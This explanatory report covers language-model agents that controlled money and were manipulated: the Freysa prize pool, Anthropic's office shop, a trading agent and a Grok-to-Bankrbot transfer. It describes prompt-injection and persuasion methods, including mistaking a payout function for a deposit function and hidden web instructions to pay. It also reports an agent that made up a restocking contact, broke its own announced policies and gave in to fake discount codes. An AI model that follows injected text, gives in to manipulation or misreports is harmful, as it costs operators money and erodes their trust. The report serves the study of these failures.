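# AI agents that control money or stock and face manipulative users

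## What these agents control, and what counts as noticing a loss

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, for example by setting prices, placing orders, answering customers or sending payments. Since late 2024, companies and small teams of developers have put such agents in charge of real prize money, office shops and simulated businesses. Other people, often with the owner's encouragement, have tried to talk the agents into losing money, with considerable success. Freysa, a language model that guarded a prize pool, was persuaded by a player to pay it out, and agents that ran office vending machines in 2025 sold goods below cost. An agent's balance usually shows whether it lost money. It is harder to find out whether the agent noticed the loss while it was still running, whether it then behaved differently, and who caused the change. Much of the evidence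 comes from the companies that ran the experiments, and some of those companies also sell the models.

### How a language model comes to hold money

A language model takes in text and produces text. It owns nothing and cannot pay anyone on its own. The operator, meaning the people or company that set up the agent and supply its money, connects the model to software that acts on some of its output. For example, the model might write a line that gives an item and a price of $3 in a format the operator has fixed. A program reads the line, changes the price at the checkout and returns a text confirmation, which the model receives before writing its next line. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper about a simulated vending-machine business, describes the simplest agent as a loop of such tool calls.

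The operator also writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation. In Project Vend, in 2025, the AI company Anthropic worked with the evaluation company Andon Labs to have its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend*, a blog post by the programmer Willison, reproduces part of the prompt. The prompt gave the model the role of a vending machine's owner and the task of generating profits, and it included the warning "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". According to Anthropic, Claude had tools to search the web, use email, take notes, talk with customers over the office messaging system, and set prices at the self-checkout.

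The agents needed notes because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, its context window, and weeks of shopkeeping produce far more than that. In most of the *Vending-Bench* experiments, the model received only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history at each step. Other systems use compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. Either way, details are lost unless the agent has written them down outside the window. The agent also has to retrieve its notes. Backlund and Petersson observed that one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a long summary of every day's sales and stock but never retrieved any of them, though they allow that writing them may have helped its reasoning.

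People did the rest of the work in the office shop. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and, without the model's knowledge, acted as the wholesaler. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, explains that the operators later gave the agent a web browser but no payment interface, so that it had to check with a human before it bought anything. "Controlling money" therefore covers different powers in selling and buying. A price cut takes effect when the agent makes it, while spending goes through a person who could refuse, although someone whose job is to place the agent's orders will not necessarily ask whether each order is a good one.

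### Why a helpful assistant bargains badly

Developers train chat assistants partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and people tend to like answers that help them and agree with them. One by-product is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and please the user. In most uses this does limited harm, because the company that deploys an assistant wants its users to be satisfied. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be genuinely helpful, which it describes as "benefiting the operators and users they interact with". In a shop, the operator is the owner and the user is the customer. A discount takes from the owner exactly what it gives the customer, so a general aim of benefiting both does not settle whether to give a customer $5 off.

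The customer is also in the conversation and can argue at length and invent facts that the agent can't check, while the owner relies on a few sentences in the system prompt. The customer can try again after a refusal. If an agent refuses 95% of requests for an unjustified discount, and the attempts are independent, a customer who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

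Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests at once. After the second phase, Anthropic wrote that the models had made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This is the developer's conjecture about its own product, and neither report compares the shopkeeper with a model that lacked the helpfulness training. The same agent also turned down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, so its training had not made it agree to everything. Claude may have had plenty of practice at refusing dangerous requests but very little at refusing low-stakes ones.

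### A scale for losses

A loss can end in several ways, and how it ends matters more than the amount, which is small in office shops. An agent might, for example, lose $10 by buying a metal cube for $50 and selling it for $40.

| Level | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Not registered | No message or note by the agent mentions the loss | The agent records a good day's sales |
| Registered when prompted | The agent acknowledges the loss after a human remark | A customer mentions the $50, and the agent agrees that the price was too low |
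| Registered unprompted | The agent states or records the loss with no such remark | The agent compares invoice and price and notes a $10 loss |
| Corrected | The agent changes the behaviour that caused the loss, or reverses the transaction | The next cube costs $60 |
| Lastingly corrected | The change holds when later customers push in the same way | The price stays at $60 through the next round of haggling |

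In this sense, an agent registers a loss when it acknowledges the loss in its messages or notes. This implies nothing about awareness. The acknowledgement can mean very little, particularly when a human prompted it, because a model that tends to agree with whoever is talking will agree with the person who points out a loss about as readily as with the person who asked for the discount. For the same reason, an agent's announcement that it will change a policy is weak evidence that it will do so. The agent in Anthropic's shop said it would end its discount codes after an employee questioned its 25% staff discount, but it was offering codes again within days.

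An agent can reach a higher level without reaching the ones below it. For example, it can raise a price for an unrelated reason and so end a loss it never noticed. The top level also requires a test that may never happen. If nobody haggles over the second cube, the $60 price is untested. Project Vend had this problem in its later months. Anthropic concedes that bad discounts fell partly because colleagues had grown tired of asking for them.

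### Who can do the correcting

The agent can stop a loss while the deployment runs, the operator can do so by changing the setup, and the developer can do so by releasing a new model. Their methods differ because of how a language model stores what it has learned.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes in response to a given text, and deployment normally doesn't change them. If a customer talks the agent out of $100, a fresh copy of the same model, with the same system prompt and empty notes, would approach the next customer exactly as the first copy approached this one. An agent can therefore learn from a loss only through its context window or its notes, which takes several steps. First, the cost and the sale price must both appear in the text the model receives. The model must then conclude that it lost money and, if that conclusion is to outlast the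 context window, save it in its notes. The saved note must be back in the window when the next customer arrives. Finally, the model must give the note more weight than that customer's persuasive story. When an agent lapses after a sincere-sounding promise, either of the last two steps could have failed, and the two failures look the same from the outside.

An operator can fix some of these links directly. The system prompt is in the model's context at every step, so the agent does not have to retrieve a rule placed there. Tools can help in a similar way. In the second phase of Project Vend, the operators changed the inventory system so that the agent could always see what it had paid for each item, and prompted it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. If an agent with such a tool refuses to sell below cost, it may well have noticed the problem unprompted, but whoever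 made the cost visible deserves part of the credit.

The developer's changes take longer but have wider effects. Anthropic's shop ran first on Claude Sonnet 3.7, then on Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic says it trained none of them specifically to run a shop, so any help from the newer models came from general improvement. Anthropic had also suggested more targeted training, using reinforcement learning to reward sound business decisions and discourage selling at a loss. Project Vend's operators changed the tools, instructions and model over the same months, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed to the later improvement.

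### The money pump

Decision theorists have also long asked whether agents stop losing money after someone exploits them. The standard illustration is the money pump, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, strongly enough to pay $1 to swap one item for another it prefers. The agent starts with A and pays a trader $1 to swap it for C. It then pays $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. The agent now holds A again and is $3 poorer. The trader can repeat these swaps, and after a hundred rounds the agent has lost $300.

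Such preferences can seem reasonable. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a candidate with three job offers: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The candidate takes the higher rank when the salaries are close and the higher salary when the gap is wide, and so prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. A dean who charges $20 a swap collects $60 by the time the candidate is back at the original offer.

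An agent that knows all three of the trader's offers in advance can escape this simple version. It foresees that if it accepts the second swap, it will also pay to get A back, and finish with A and $3 less. It prefers C to that, so it stops after the first trade. Gustafsson describes a sequence that exploits even an agent that looks ahead like this. The agent holds A and can pay $1 immediately to keep it and end the game. If it declines, it can take B and stop. If it declines again, it chooses between C and A. Reasoning backwards, the agent would take C over A at the last step, and therefore B over C at the middle one. Its first choice is then between B and A less $1, so it pays. If it had refused every offer, it would have kept A for free.

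*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses arguments of this kind to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems will work to make their own behaviour approximate rational economic behaviour. Omohundro explained the mechanism in a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money, which pushes the agent towards rationality, but only where somebody is currently exploiting it. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would go further and remove every vulnerability it could find, if doing so "is not too expensive in terms of resources". At the limit it would maximise expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number, weighting the numbers by probability and taking the action with the highest total.

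The proviso about expense allows many exceptions, and the agent must be able to rewrite itself, which a shop agent with fixed weights cannot do. When exploitation in a shop leads to repairs, the operator, who bears the loss, or the developer may make them.

The main objection concerns the step from "not exploitable" to "maximises expected utility". Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for it and found that none of them establishes it. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, says that an agent is representable as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It does not mention exploitation at all. Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief and leave its preferences free. (Andrews and Sarkar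 (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found guaranteed-profit bets against models' probability forecasts, which is a fault of that other kind.)

Thornley's counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences. It has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. If it were merely indifferent, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg. A trader might get it to swap the egg for the album, then the album for a slightly worse egg. The agent can prevent this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent completely and never makes it act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it has foresight and it knows the offers in advance. The agent still does not maximise expected utility. *Money-Pump Arguments*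 argues against defences that rely on sticking to a plan, but it concerns what rationality requires, whereas Omohundro forecasts what machines will do.

Thornley's policy doesn't help the agent in the $3 loop, because that agent's strict preferences are not transitive. His objection undermines the belief that avoiding losses forces the whole package, though it's still plausible that a capable system would get rid of cycles. In a summary of work by the philosopher Adam Bales, Harris distinguishes a more basic premise, that AI will avoid exploitation, and reports that Bales rejects it too. Shops and prize pools have some bearing on this more basic premise.

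They have less bearing on cyclic preferences. A shop agent that drops its discount policy when a customer asks is inconsistent, but that doesn't show that its preferences are cyclic. Money-pump arguments assume that the agent's preferences stay constant and that it knows every offer in advance, and Gustafsson stresses that losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. Haggling violates both assumptions. The customer may give the agent false information, the earlier policy may no longer be in the context window, or the agent may rank a happy customer above a profitable sale, which is a transitive preference even though it is bad for the owner.

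Studies that directly test whether models' choices form cycles disagree, and they use questionnaires rather than trading. *Utility Engineering* (2025) put the probability of a cycle below 1% for the largest models it examined. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and found that their choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, although changing an option's position in the menu could change the value a model attached to it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found significant violations of transitivity in seven open-weight models, over jokes, moral dilemmas and even factual comparisons. No single noisy ranking could explain these violations. They suggest that each model has several internally consistent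 rankings and uses one of them for any given answer. If something similar happens in a shop, two customers who make the same request on the same afternoon could get different prices even though the policy hasn't changed.

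## Freysa, a prize pool guarded by a language model

On 22 November 2024, developers launched a game around Freysa, a language model that controlled a pool of cryptocurrency. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and the first player to talk it into releasing the pool would keep the money. In the system prompt, the developers told the model never to give people money and warned that it would fail if it did. The model could call two functions, one to approve a transfer and one to reject it. Players could read the system prompt and the source code. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, approved of this because he distrusts challenges that depend on a hidden prompt. A player had won by 29 November.

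### The rules and the prize

The first message cost $10, and the price rose 0.78% with each message after that, up to a cap of $4,500. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 70% of the fees went into the prize pool. By the end, 195 players had sent 482 messages, and the winner received $47,316.05.

Willison gives the prize as about $45,000. The difference probably comes from rounding and the exchange rate, because the pool was in ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The Decoder reports that it held 13.19 ETH, which is worth $47,316 at $3,587 per ether and $45,000 at $3,412. The price of the last message varies in the same way, from $444.36 in Willison's account to $449.22 in a later article by The Block. The Decoder's claim that fees eventually reached $4,500 must be a mistake, since a price that starts at $10 and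 rises by 0.78% with each message takes almost 800 messages to reach the cap.

The size of the pool can also be checked from the rules. If the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the last, the 482 messages cost 10 × (1.0078⁴⁸² − 1) / 0.0078, or about $52,960 in total, with roughly half of that coming from the last 89. The pool's 70% share is about $37,070. According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the published code, the pool started at $3,000. Adding that gives about $40,070, which is still some $7,200 less than the winner received.

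A rise in the price of ether would account for part of the gap. The formula puts the last message at about $420, and Willison's figure is 6% higher. Raising the whole pool by the same 6% gives about $42,400, which leaves roughly $4,900 that the rules don't explain. Someone may have paid money directly into the pool, or the count of 482 may leave out some paid messages, though The Block and Willison mention neither.

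Most of the prize was therefore the players' own money. The developers put in $3,000, and the 30% of fees that stayed out of the pool came to nearly $16,000 under the formula. The developers would not have kept the pool even if the agent had never released the money. According to Starlog's *Freysa*, another description of the code, a timer would have started after 1,500 messages, and the game would then have ended after an hour without a new message. The last player to write would have received 10% of the pool, and all the participants would have shared the rest in proportion to the number of messages they had sent.

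So the agent failed at the task in its system prompt, but its operators did not lose money as a shop's owner would. The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classes the payout as an unauthorised transfer and a harm to property. This classification is hard to reconcile with rules that promised the pool to whoever could get it. The other 194 players were the ones who ended up worse off, because they had paid to take part in a contest they lost.

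### What an attempt was worth

A player who pays $444.36 for a chance at $47,316.05 breaks even on average if the chance of success is about 0.94%. Only one of the 482 messages succeeded, a rate of about 0.21%. At that rate, a $444.36 message would return about $98 on average, a loss of about $346.

The winner may still have made a good bet, because some messages had better odds than others. Players could study the system prompt and the code, and some were surely better at this than others. A message with a 1 in 50 chance of working had an expected payout of about $946 and cost $444 to send.

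The rising fee hardly changed this calculation, because 70% of each fee went into the prize pool. If the next message costs p dollars, the fees paid so far add up to (p − 10) / 0.0078, so the pool holds 3,000 + 0.7 × (p − 10) / 0.0078, or roughly 2,100 + 90p. The break-even chance is p divided by the pool. It starts at 0.33% for the first message ($10 against $3,000) and never exceeds about 1 in 90, or 1.1%, however high the price goes. Once the price reached its cap, the pool would keep growing, so the break-even chance would fall with each message. A player who was confident of doing better than 1 in 90 therefore had a reason to pay at any point in the game.

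Freysa refused 481 of 482 messages, or 99.8%, and still lost everything it held. To have a 95% chance of getting through 1,500 independent attempts, an agent would have to give in less than once in 29,000. If players learn from one another's failures, later attempts are better than earlier ones, and the agent's failure rate on the early attempts would have to be lower still.

### What the agent could remember and undo

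The winner, known as p0pular.eth, led the agent to treat the function that pays money out as one that accepts deposits. This failure differs from the generosity that Anthropic reported in its shopkeeper. An agent that mistakes a payout for a deposit can empty the pool while following its rule against giving money away, as it interprets that rule, so it is not clear that a more strongly worded rule would have helped.

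The agent had some memory of the game. Starlog describes a model with a context window of at least 50,000 tokens, with room for at least ten earlier user messages. SourcePulse describes an agent that learns from all past interactions and adapts its defences. If the model's weights stayed fixed, it could do this only by having old attempts in its context window when a new one arrived. It isn't clear that this would help. A long run of refusals might make another refusal more likely, but the window would also fill up with text that players wrote to mislead the model.

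Neither this memory nor a different model could have helped the agent correct the loss after the payout. When the agent approved a transfer, a smart contract (a program on the blockchain that moves money according to fixed rules) sent the whole pool to the player. Starlog notes that no human had to approve it. Neither of the agent's two functions could retrieve the money, and nobody can cancel a confirmed transfer on this kind of blockchain. The recipient would have to return it voluntarily. The payout also ended the game, so the agent had no more customers to serve, prices to set or daily accounts in which to note what had happened.

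The agent's account on X afterwards posted a statement that began "Humanity has prevailed" and said that Freysa had met a persuasive human and that the transfer "was approved". Coinspeaker's *Freysa AI Surrenders $47,000 Prize after Clever User Exploits Language Loophole* adds that the agent claimed to have learned much from the 195 people who took part.

At face value, the statement acknowledges the payout, but there are good reasons not to count it as registering a loss. The game's two functions approved or rejected transfers, and neither posted on X, so the developers may have written the statement or had a model write it. It refers to Freysa in the third person and treats the payout as a happy ending, without mentioning the rule the agent had broken. It also came after the deployment ended, when acknowledging the loss could no longer affect the agent's actions.

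### The later rounds

The developers ran more rounds over the following weeks. In an email interview they arranged for The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the agent claimed that "my systems naturally become more resistant to manipulation". By then players had won all three completed rounds and more than $80,000.

| Round | Prize | What the developers set up | How a player won |
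|---|---|---|---|
| Act I | $47,316 | The agent guards the pool; messages cost up to $4,500 | The agent mistook the payout function for one that takes deposits |
| Act II | $12,920 | A similar task; messages cost at most $20 | In a similar way |
| Act III | $20,843 | The agent must be brought to say "I love you" over five messages; the prompt starts out hidden | The agent expressed love for the player |
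| Meme Engine | $15,632 | The agent judges memes | The player set off the software's test mode |

Act II is the most useful comparison, because the task was nearly the same and the agent had supposedly learned from Act I. The Block reports that the agent lost in a similar way, so whatever it had learned, if anything, did not prevent a second defeat. The developers had also cut the maximum message fee from $4,500 to $20, because the earlier prices had deterred people. Cheaper messages allow more attempts, so the second defeat shows that the agent could still be persuaded, but not that it was as easy to persuade as before.

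The other rounds tested different things. In Act III the developers wanted players to get the agent to declare its love, so doing so was not a failure at its task. The Meme Engine was a contest for the best submission, and Alea Research's account of how a player won it suggests a fault in the scaffolding more than in the model's judgement. A fifth round paid $6,842 for contributions to an encyclopedia. In *Freysa*, onchainlu puts the total for the five rounds at over $103,000. The later Act IV was a contest among players' AI "twins", which answered polls and competed for a prize of more than $200,000, according to Bankless.

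Freysa's defences changed only when people changed them. Alea Research describes a "guardian angel", a second model that screens messages for manipulation before the main agent acts. The developers probably added it after the first round, because in Starlog's account of the published code the agent decides alone. They also hid the system prompt at the start of Act III. The agent told The Block that it had "discovered the vital importance of keeping my directive private", but the decision was more likely the developers'. According to an admiring account by onchainlu, a committee of people must approve every update to the agent's software.

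onchainlu also describes secure hardware that prevents anyone, including the agent's creators, from interfering with its core operations between updates. That protects the money from a dishonest operator. It offers no protection from a persuasive player, who has no need to interfere with the software, and it makes it harder for an honest operator to step in when the agent is about to make a mistake. The secure hardware makes sure that the model's decision takes effect, and in the first two rounds the model's decision was the weak point.

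### Live wallets outside the game

The closest thing to Freysa outside a game is Lobstar Wilde, an experimental trading agent. In February 2026 its creator, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gave it a wallet with $50,000 and the task of turning this into $1 million. It also had an account on X, where it talked to strangers and sometimes sent them small tips. One of them asked for 4 SOL, a little over $300 in cryptocurrency, saying his uncle needed treatment for tetanus caught from a lobster. The agent sent him its entire holding of a memecoin, 52.43 million tokens. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the transfer at about $441,000, while Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts it at roughly $250,000 at the time. Both figures probably overstate what the recipient could have got, since selling so many tokens at once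 would push the price down.

The story about the uncle persuaded the agent to make a gift, but Sikder reports that the agent sent 1,000 times as many tokens as it intended, so around 99.9% of the loss was an error. COIN360 cites observers who think the agent confused the units people use for tokens with the much smaller units that the blockchain records. *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (The Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026) instead says that a crash erased the agent's memory of its existing balance but left it in control of the wallet, and that it then mistook its whole holding for tokens it had recently bought.

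Unlike Freysa, Lobstar Wilde was still running after its loss. COIN360 reports that it acknowledged the error on X shortly afterwards, which counts as registering the loss, though it's unclear whether a person had commented on it first. It could not reverse the transfer. It kept giving tokens to strangers on X, the practice that had exposed it to the request. The Bitcoin Street Journal reports that it gave them to users for completing tasks, and according to Sikder the amounts were smaller. This may be because the agent had corrected its arithmetic, or simply because it had far fewer tokens left.

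ForkLog explains that unknown people had created the memecoin under the agent's name and directed its fees to the agent's wallet. The tokens were a gift from these strangers, and the transfer did not include the $50,000 that Pash had put in, so it is less obvious than the headlines suggest who bore the loss.

Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that in May 2026 a user got Grok, the chatbot on X, to pass a disguised instruction to Bankrbot, a separate system with access to crypto wallets. Bankrbot then moved tokens worth about $200,000. The attacker reportedly sold them and deleted the account. This was a prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text from an outsider as an instruction to carry out. The attacker didn't haggle or appeal to sympathy, and Grok didn't flag the request. The division of labour between the two systems seems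 to have mattered more than any argument, because Grok read the attacker's message while Bankrbot held the wallet and treated Grok's output as an order.

Attackers have also tried to reach agents without talking to them. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described websites with hidden text instructing visiting agents to make small cryptocurrency payments (also covered in Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Zscaler tested an agent with a payment tool on one such site, using 26 different models, and four of them paid (SC Media, *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*). The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount specified on the site, so there is no evidence here that the attempts took money from anyone.

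Other thefts that involve crypto and "AI agents" don't belong in this group. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes malware that poses as a trading agent and replaces the victim's wallet software with a copy that sends the password to the thieves. *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* (Frances) covers services that sit between an agent and its language model. Researchers tested 428 of them and found nine that inserted malicious code into the agent's tool calls, and one that took ether from a researcher's wallet. Neither kind of theft required anyone to persuade a model, and even an agent with perfect judgement would have lost the money, so these cases don't show how well agents resist manipulation.

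### How far a game resembles ordinary use

Seth Geftic, a marketing executive at the security company Huntress, told PYMNTS in *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say* that the Freysa game "does not teach us anything new". In his view, it exploited a known weakness, and the safeguards on AI systems in finance and health care would have blocked the attack. His skepticism has some basis. Freysa's developers gathered people who wanted to break the agent, showed them its instructions and offered them a growing reward, whereas most people who write to a customer-service agent want an answer to a question. One success in 482 messages therefore does not show how often a customer-service agent would lose money on an average day.

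The Grok transfer suggests that Geftic was too confident about deployed systems in general, although neither Grok nor Bankrbot is a bank. The game was also easier for the agent than ordinary use in some ways. Players paid for each message, while customers can usually write to a shop for free. Messages were limited to 1,000 characters, which rules out the long, patient conversations that a shopkeeper has to deal with.

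Models have become much harder to fool since 2024. Willison (2026) discusses a more recent challenge in which all 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed, and he credits the training AI companies now use to protect their models against such attacks. He still advises against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a better method might get through. Even if the attempts were independent and typical of what an attacker would try, 6,000 straight failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 1 in 2,000. An agent that could be fooled at that rate would lose a game of 1,500 messages about half the time. The setup can matter as much as the model. *APort Vault* (2026) draws on a similar contest against a payment agent in which nobody won the top prize, but a separate layer of software also had to authorise the payments.

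The usual advice is to have a person check payments. Geftic recommends that an AI system pass withdrawals and similar requests to a human. Alexandr Sharilov, the head of CoinDataFlow, told PYMNTS that both an AI system and a person should approve each payment, much as the operators of some office vending machines require for purchases. This would very likely have saved Freysa's pool, since a person who saw a request to send out $47,000 would not have mistaken it for a deposit. But a person can't check everything, and the sums in Zscaler's cases were only $1 to $5. Zscaler suspects that the attackers chose such small sums to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid attention.

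An operator who never wants an agent to pay anyone can simply leave out the payment function. Freysa had one only because the game needed it. Its task was also unusually clear, because it was supposed to refuse every request for money. A shop's agent can't refuse everyone, because it has to agree to most of what customers ask, and some of them are owed a refund or a better price. An honest customer and a dishonest one may also send it exactly the same message.

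## Project Vend, first phase

Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025 and dealt with both kinds of customer. It lost about a fifth of its starting money. Anthropic nicknamed this agent Claudius to distinguish it from Claude's more ordinary uses.

### The fridge and its manager

The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout, and customers paid through the Venmo app. The idea came from Andon Labs. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a June 2026 podcast interview, the company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, explain that they had already built a simulated vending business and wanted to try a real one, but expected vandalism in a public place. Anthropic, which was already paying them to test its models, offered them space. Both companies therefore had a stake in how the shop did.

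The system prompt gave the agent the goal of making a profit, a starting balance and some practical facts. The machine held about 10 items per slot and the storeroom about 30 of each product, and Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work but answered questions for free. The operators also told the agent it could sell more than snacks and drinks. The agent decided what to stock, when to reorder, what to charge and how to answer customers, who wrote to it on Slack, the office messaging system. It tracked its balances and expected cash flow in its notes.

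The prompt's only firm limit on losses was the bankruptcy rule. TIME put the shop's net worth at $1,000 at the start and just under $800 at the end, so by those figures it never came near bankruptcy. At that rate it could have kept losing money for another three or four months, or somewhat less if much of its wealth was in unsold stock. An agent cannot use a rule like this to tell whether a particular sale is a bad one.

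The agent did some things well. When a customer asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. When another suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service to take them. So the agent could change how it ran the business after a single customer remark, at least when the change meant offering customers more.

### Discounts and gifts

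Customers got many discount codes just by asking for them on Slack. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that the agent often gave in to "appeals to fairness", such as the complaint that a colleague had a code and the customer didn't. This argument gets stronger each time it works, because the next customer can point to one more colleague with a discount.

Other customers invented reasons for the agent to give them discounts or free goods. In a video by Anthropic, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, an employee describes persuading the agent that he was the company's "preeminent legal influencer". It gave him a 10% discount code for his followers. When somebody mentioned the code while buying something expensive, the agent rewarded the employee with a free tungsten cube, and other employees then claimed to be influencers too. Shops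 do pay people who bring in new customers, but the agent did not need the publicity, because nearly all its customers worked in the same office and already knew about the fridge.

Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article *What Is Claude?* adds that employees made up discount codes, which the agent accepted, and that one worker got 100% off. Accepting a fake code is a different weakness from giving in to a plea, because the code is a false claim about the shop's records that the agent could catch by checking a list of valid codes.

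The agent also let many people use discount codes after it had quoted them a price. These discounts may have gone to people who were willing to pay full price, whereas discounts offered in advance might have attracted extra buyers. It gave other goods away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Nobody has published a total for the discounts and gifts, so their share of the shop's loss is unknown.

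### The tungsten cubes

As a joke, one employee asked the agent for a cube of tungsten, a metal so dense that even a small cube is surprisingly heavy. Others joined in, and the agent was soon taking orders for what it called "specialty metal items". According to Anthropic, it quoted prices without doing any research. It offered the items for less than they cost, though they could have carried a high margin.

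TIME reports that the agent ordered around 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss. If they were all the same product, the order exceeded the storage space mentioned in the system prompt by about a third. Andon Labs, acting as the wholesaler, evidently filled the order anyway. Its staff had little reason to object, because the company's role was to carry out the agent's decisions and observe the results.

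The cubes involved less manipulation than the discounts did. Customers created the demand, and some were surely enjoying the joke, but the agent chose the low price, and customers who accepted it hadn't necessarily tricked anyone. The agent would have made the same mistake with an honest customer who had a practical use for a cube.

### Reading the chart

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes a chart, published by Anthropic, of the shop's net value from 13 March to 17 April 2025. The value fell after a large purchase of metal cubes, recovered briefly and then dropped sharply. Inc. puts the final value at around $770, slightly below TIME's figure, so the shop lost between $200 and $230, or 20% to 23% of its starting value.

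Much of the loss may have happened in one day. Lewis-Kraus reports that an accidental fire sale of tungsten cubes reduced the shop's net worth by 17% one day in April. If the shop was worth between $800 and $1,000 that morning, it lost between $136 and $170, well over half of the loss for the whole period. Spread over 40 cubes, that is about $4 each.

The accounts differ on what caused the steepest drop. Lewis-Kraus blames the sale of the cubes, The Decoder blames efforts to boost sales, and Anthropic, in its caption, blames the purchase of cubes "that were then to be sold for less than what Claudius paid". Buying stock doesn't normally reduce a shop's net value, because the shop exchanges cash for goods worth the same amount. Anthropic's explanation makes sense if the chart valued the cubes at the price the agent meant to charge. The loss would then have appeared on the chart before most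 of the cubes were sold, when the agent could still have raised the price. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agent could see the net value.

The agent had its balance and its notes, and it could have compared what it paid for a cube with what it charged. Anthropic describes no case in which the agent made this comparison and mentioned the loss unprompted.

### Money lost without any persuasion

A customer offered the agent $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. The sale would have earned $85 before delivery costs, equal to around 40% of the shop's eventual loss. The chart doesn't include this missed profit.

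For a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. Lewis-Kraus instead reports that the agent itself made payments to the invented account. Anthropic's version is more likely, since none of the tools it lists could send money through Venmo. Neither source gives the amount involved or explains how the mistake ended, so it's unclear whether the agent or a customer corrected it.

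The agent could raise prices but rarely did. Anthropic found only one increase in response to high demand, when the agent raised the price of Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95.

### The 25% staff discount

The clearest test of whether the agent could correct itself concerned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees. A staff discount makes sense when most customers are not staff, but an employee pointed out that 99% of this shop's customers worked at Anthropic. The average discount was therefore 24.75%, and almost nobody paid the list price.

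The agent could have given everybody 25% off without losing money if it had set its list prices at least a third above cost. An item that cost $3, for example, would have been listed at $4 and sold for $3. But the agent quoted some prices without knowing the cost, and then took 25% off.

Anthropic reports no sign that the agent had questioned the discount before the employee spoke, so until then the problem was at the bottom of the scale. The agent began its reply with "You make an excellent point!" and agreed that the customers were heavily concentrated among Anthropic staff. At most, this counts as registering the loss when prompted, because in the part of the reply that Anthropic quotes, the agent goes on to mention "opportunities and challenges" but not lost money.

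After further discussion, the agent announced that it would simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes. Anthropic writes that it returned to offering codes within days, so it probably did stop for a short time.

Each improvement came after a remark from a human. Anthropic has not published the notes that might show whether the agent lost track of its new policy or remembered it and gave in to customers anyway. The Decoder says the agent sometimes recognised inefficient pricing but never stuck to changes for long, though Anthropic describes only one such case in any detail, the staff discount.

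The agent responded worse to a similar remark about Coke Zero. It was selling cans for $3.00 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. When a customer pointed this out, the agent made no correction, not even a temporary one, and it is not clear that it conceded the point.

The comparison counts against the idea that the agent did whatever people wanted. Nobody was pleading with it to keep charging $3.00. An agent eager to please would have cut the price or stopped stocking the drink, either of which would have been easy. The difference may be that the employee kept discussing the staff discount, while the remark about Coke Zero was made in passing, but with only two examples this is a guess.

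### Recovery through a false story

On 31 March the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

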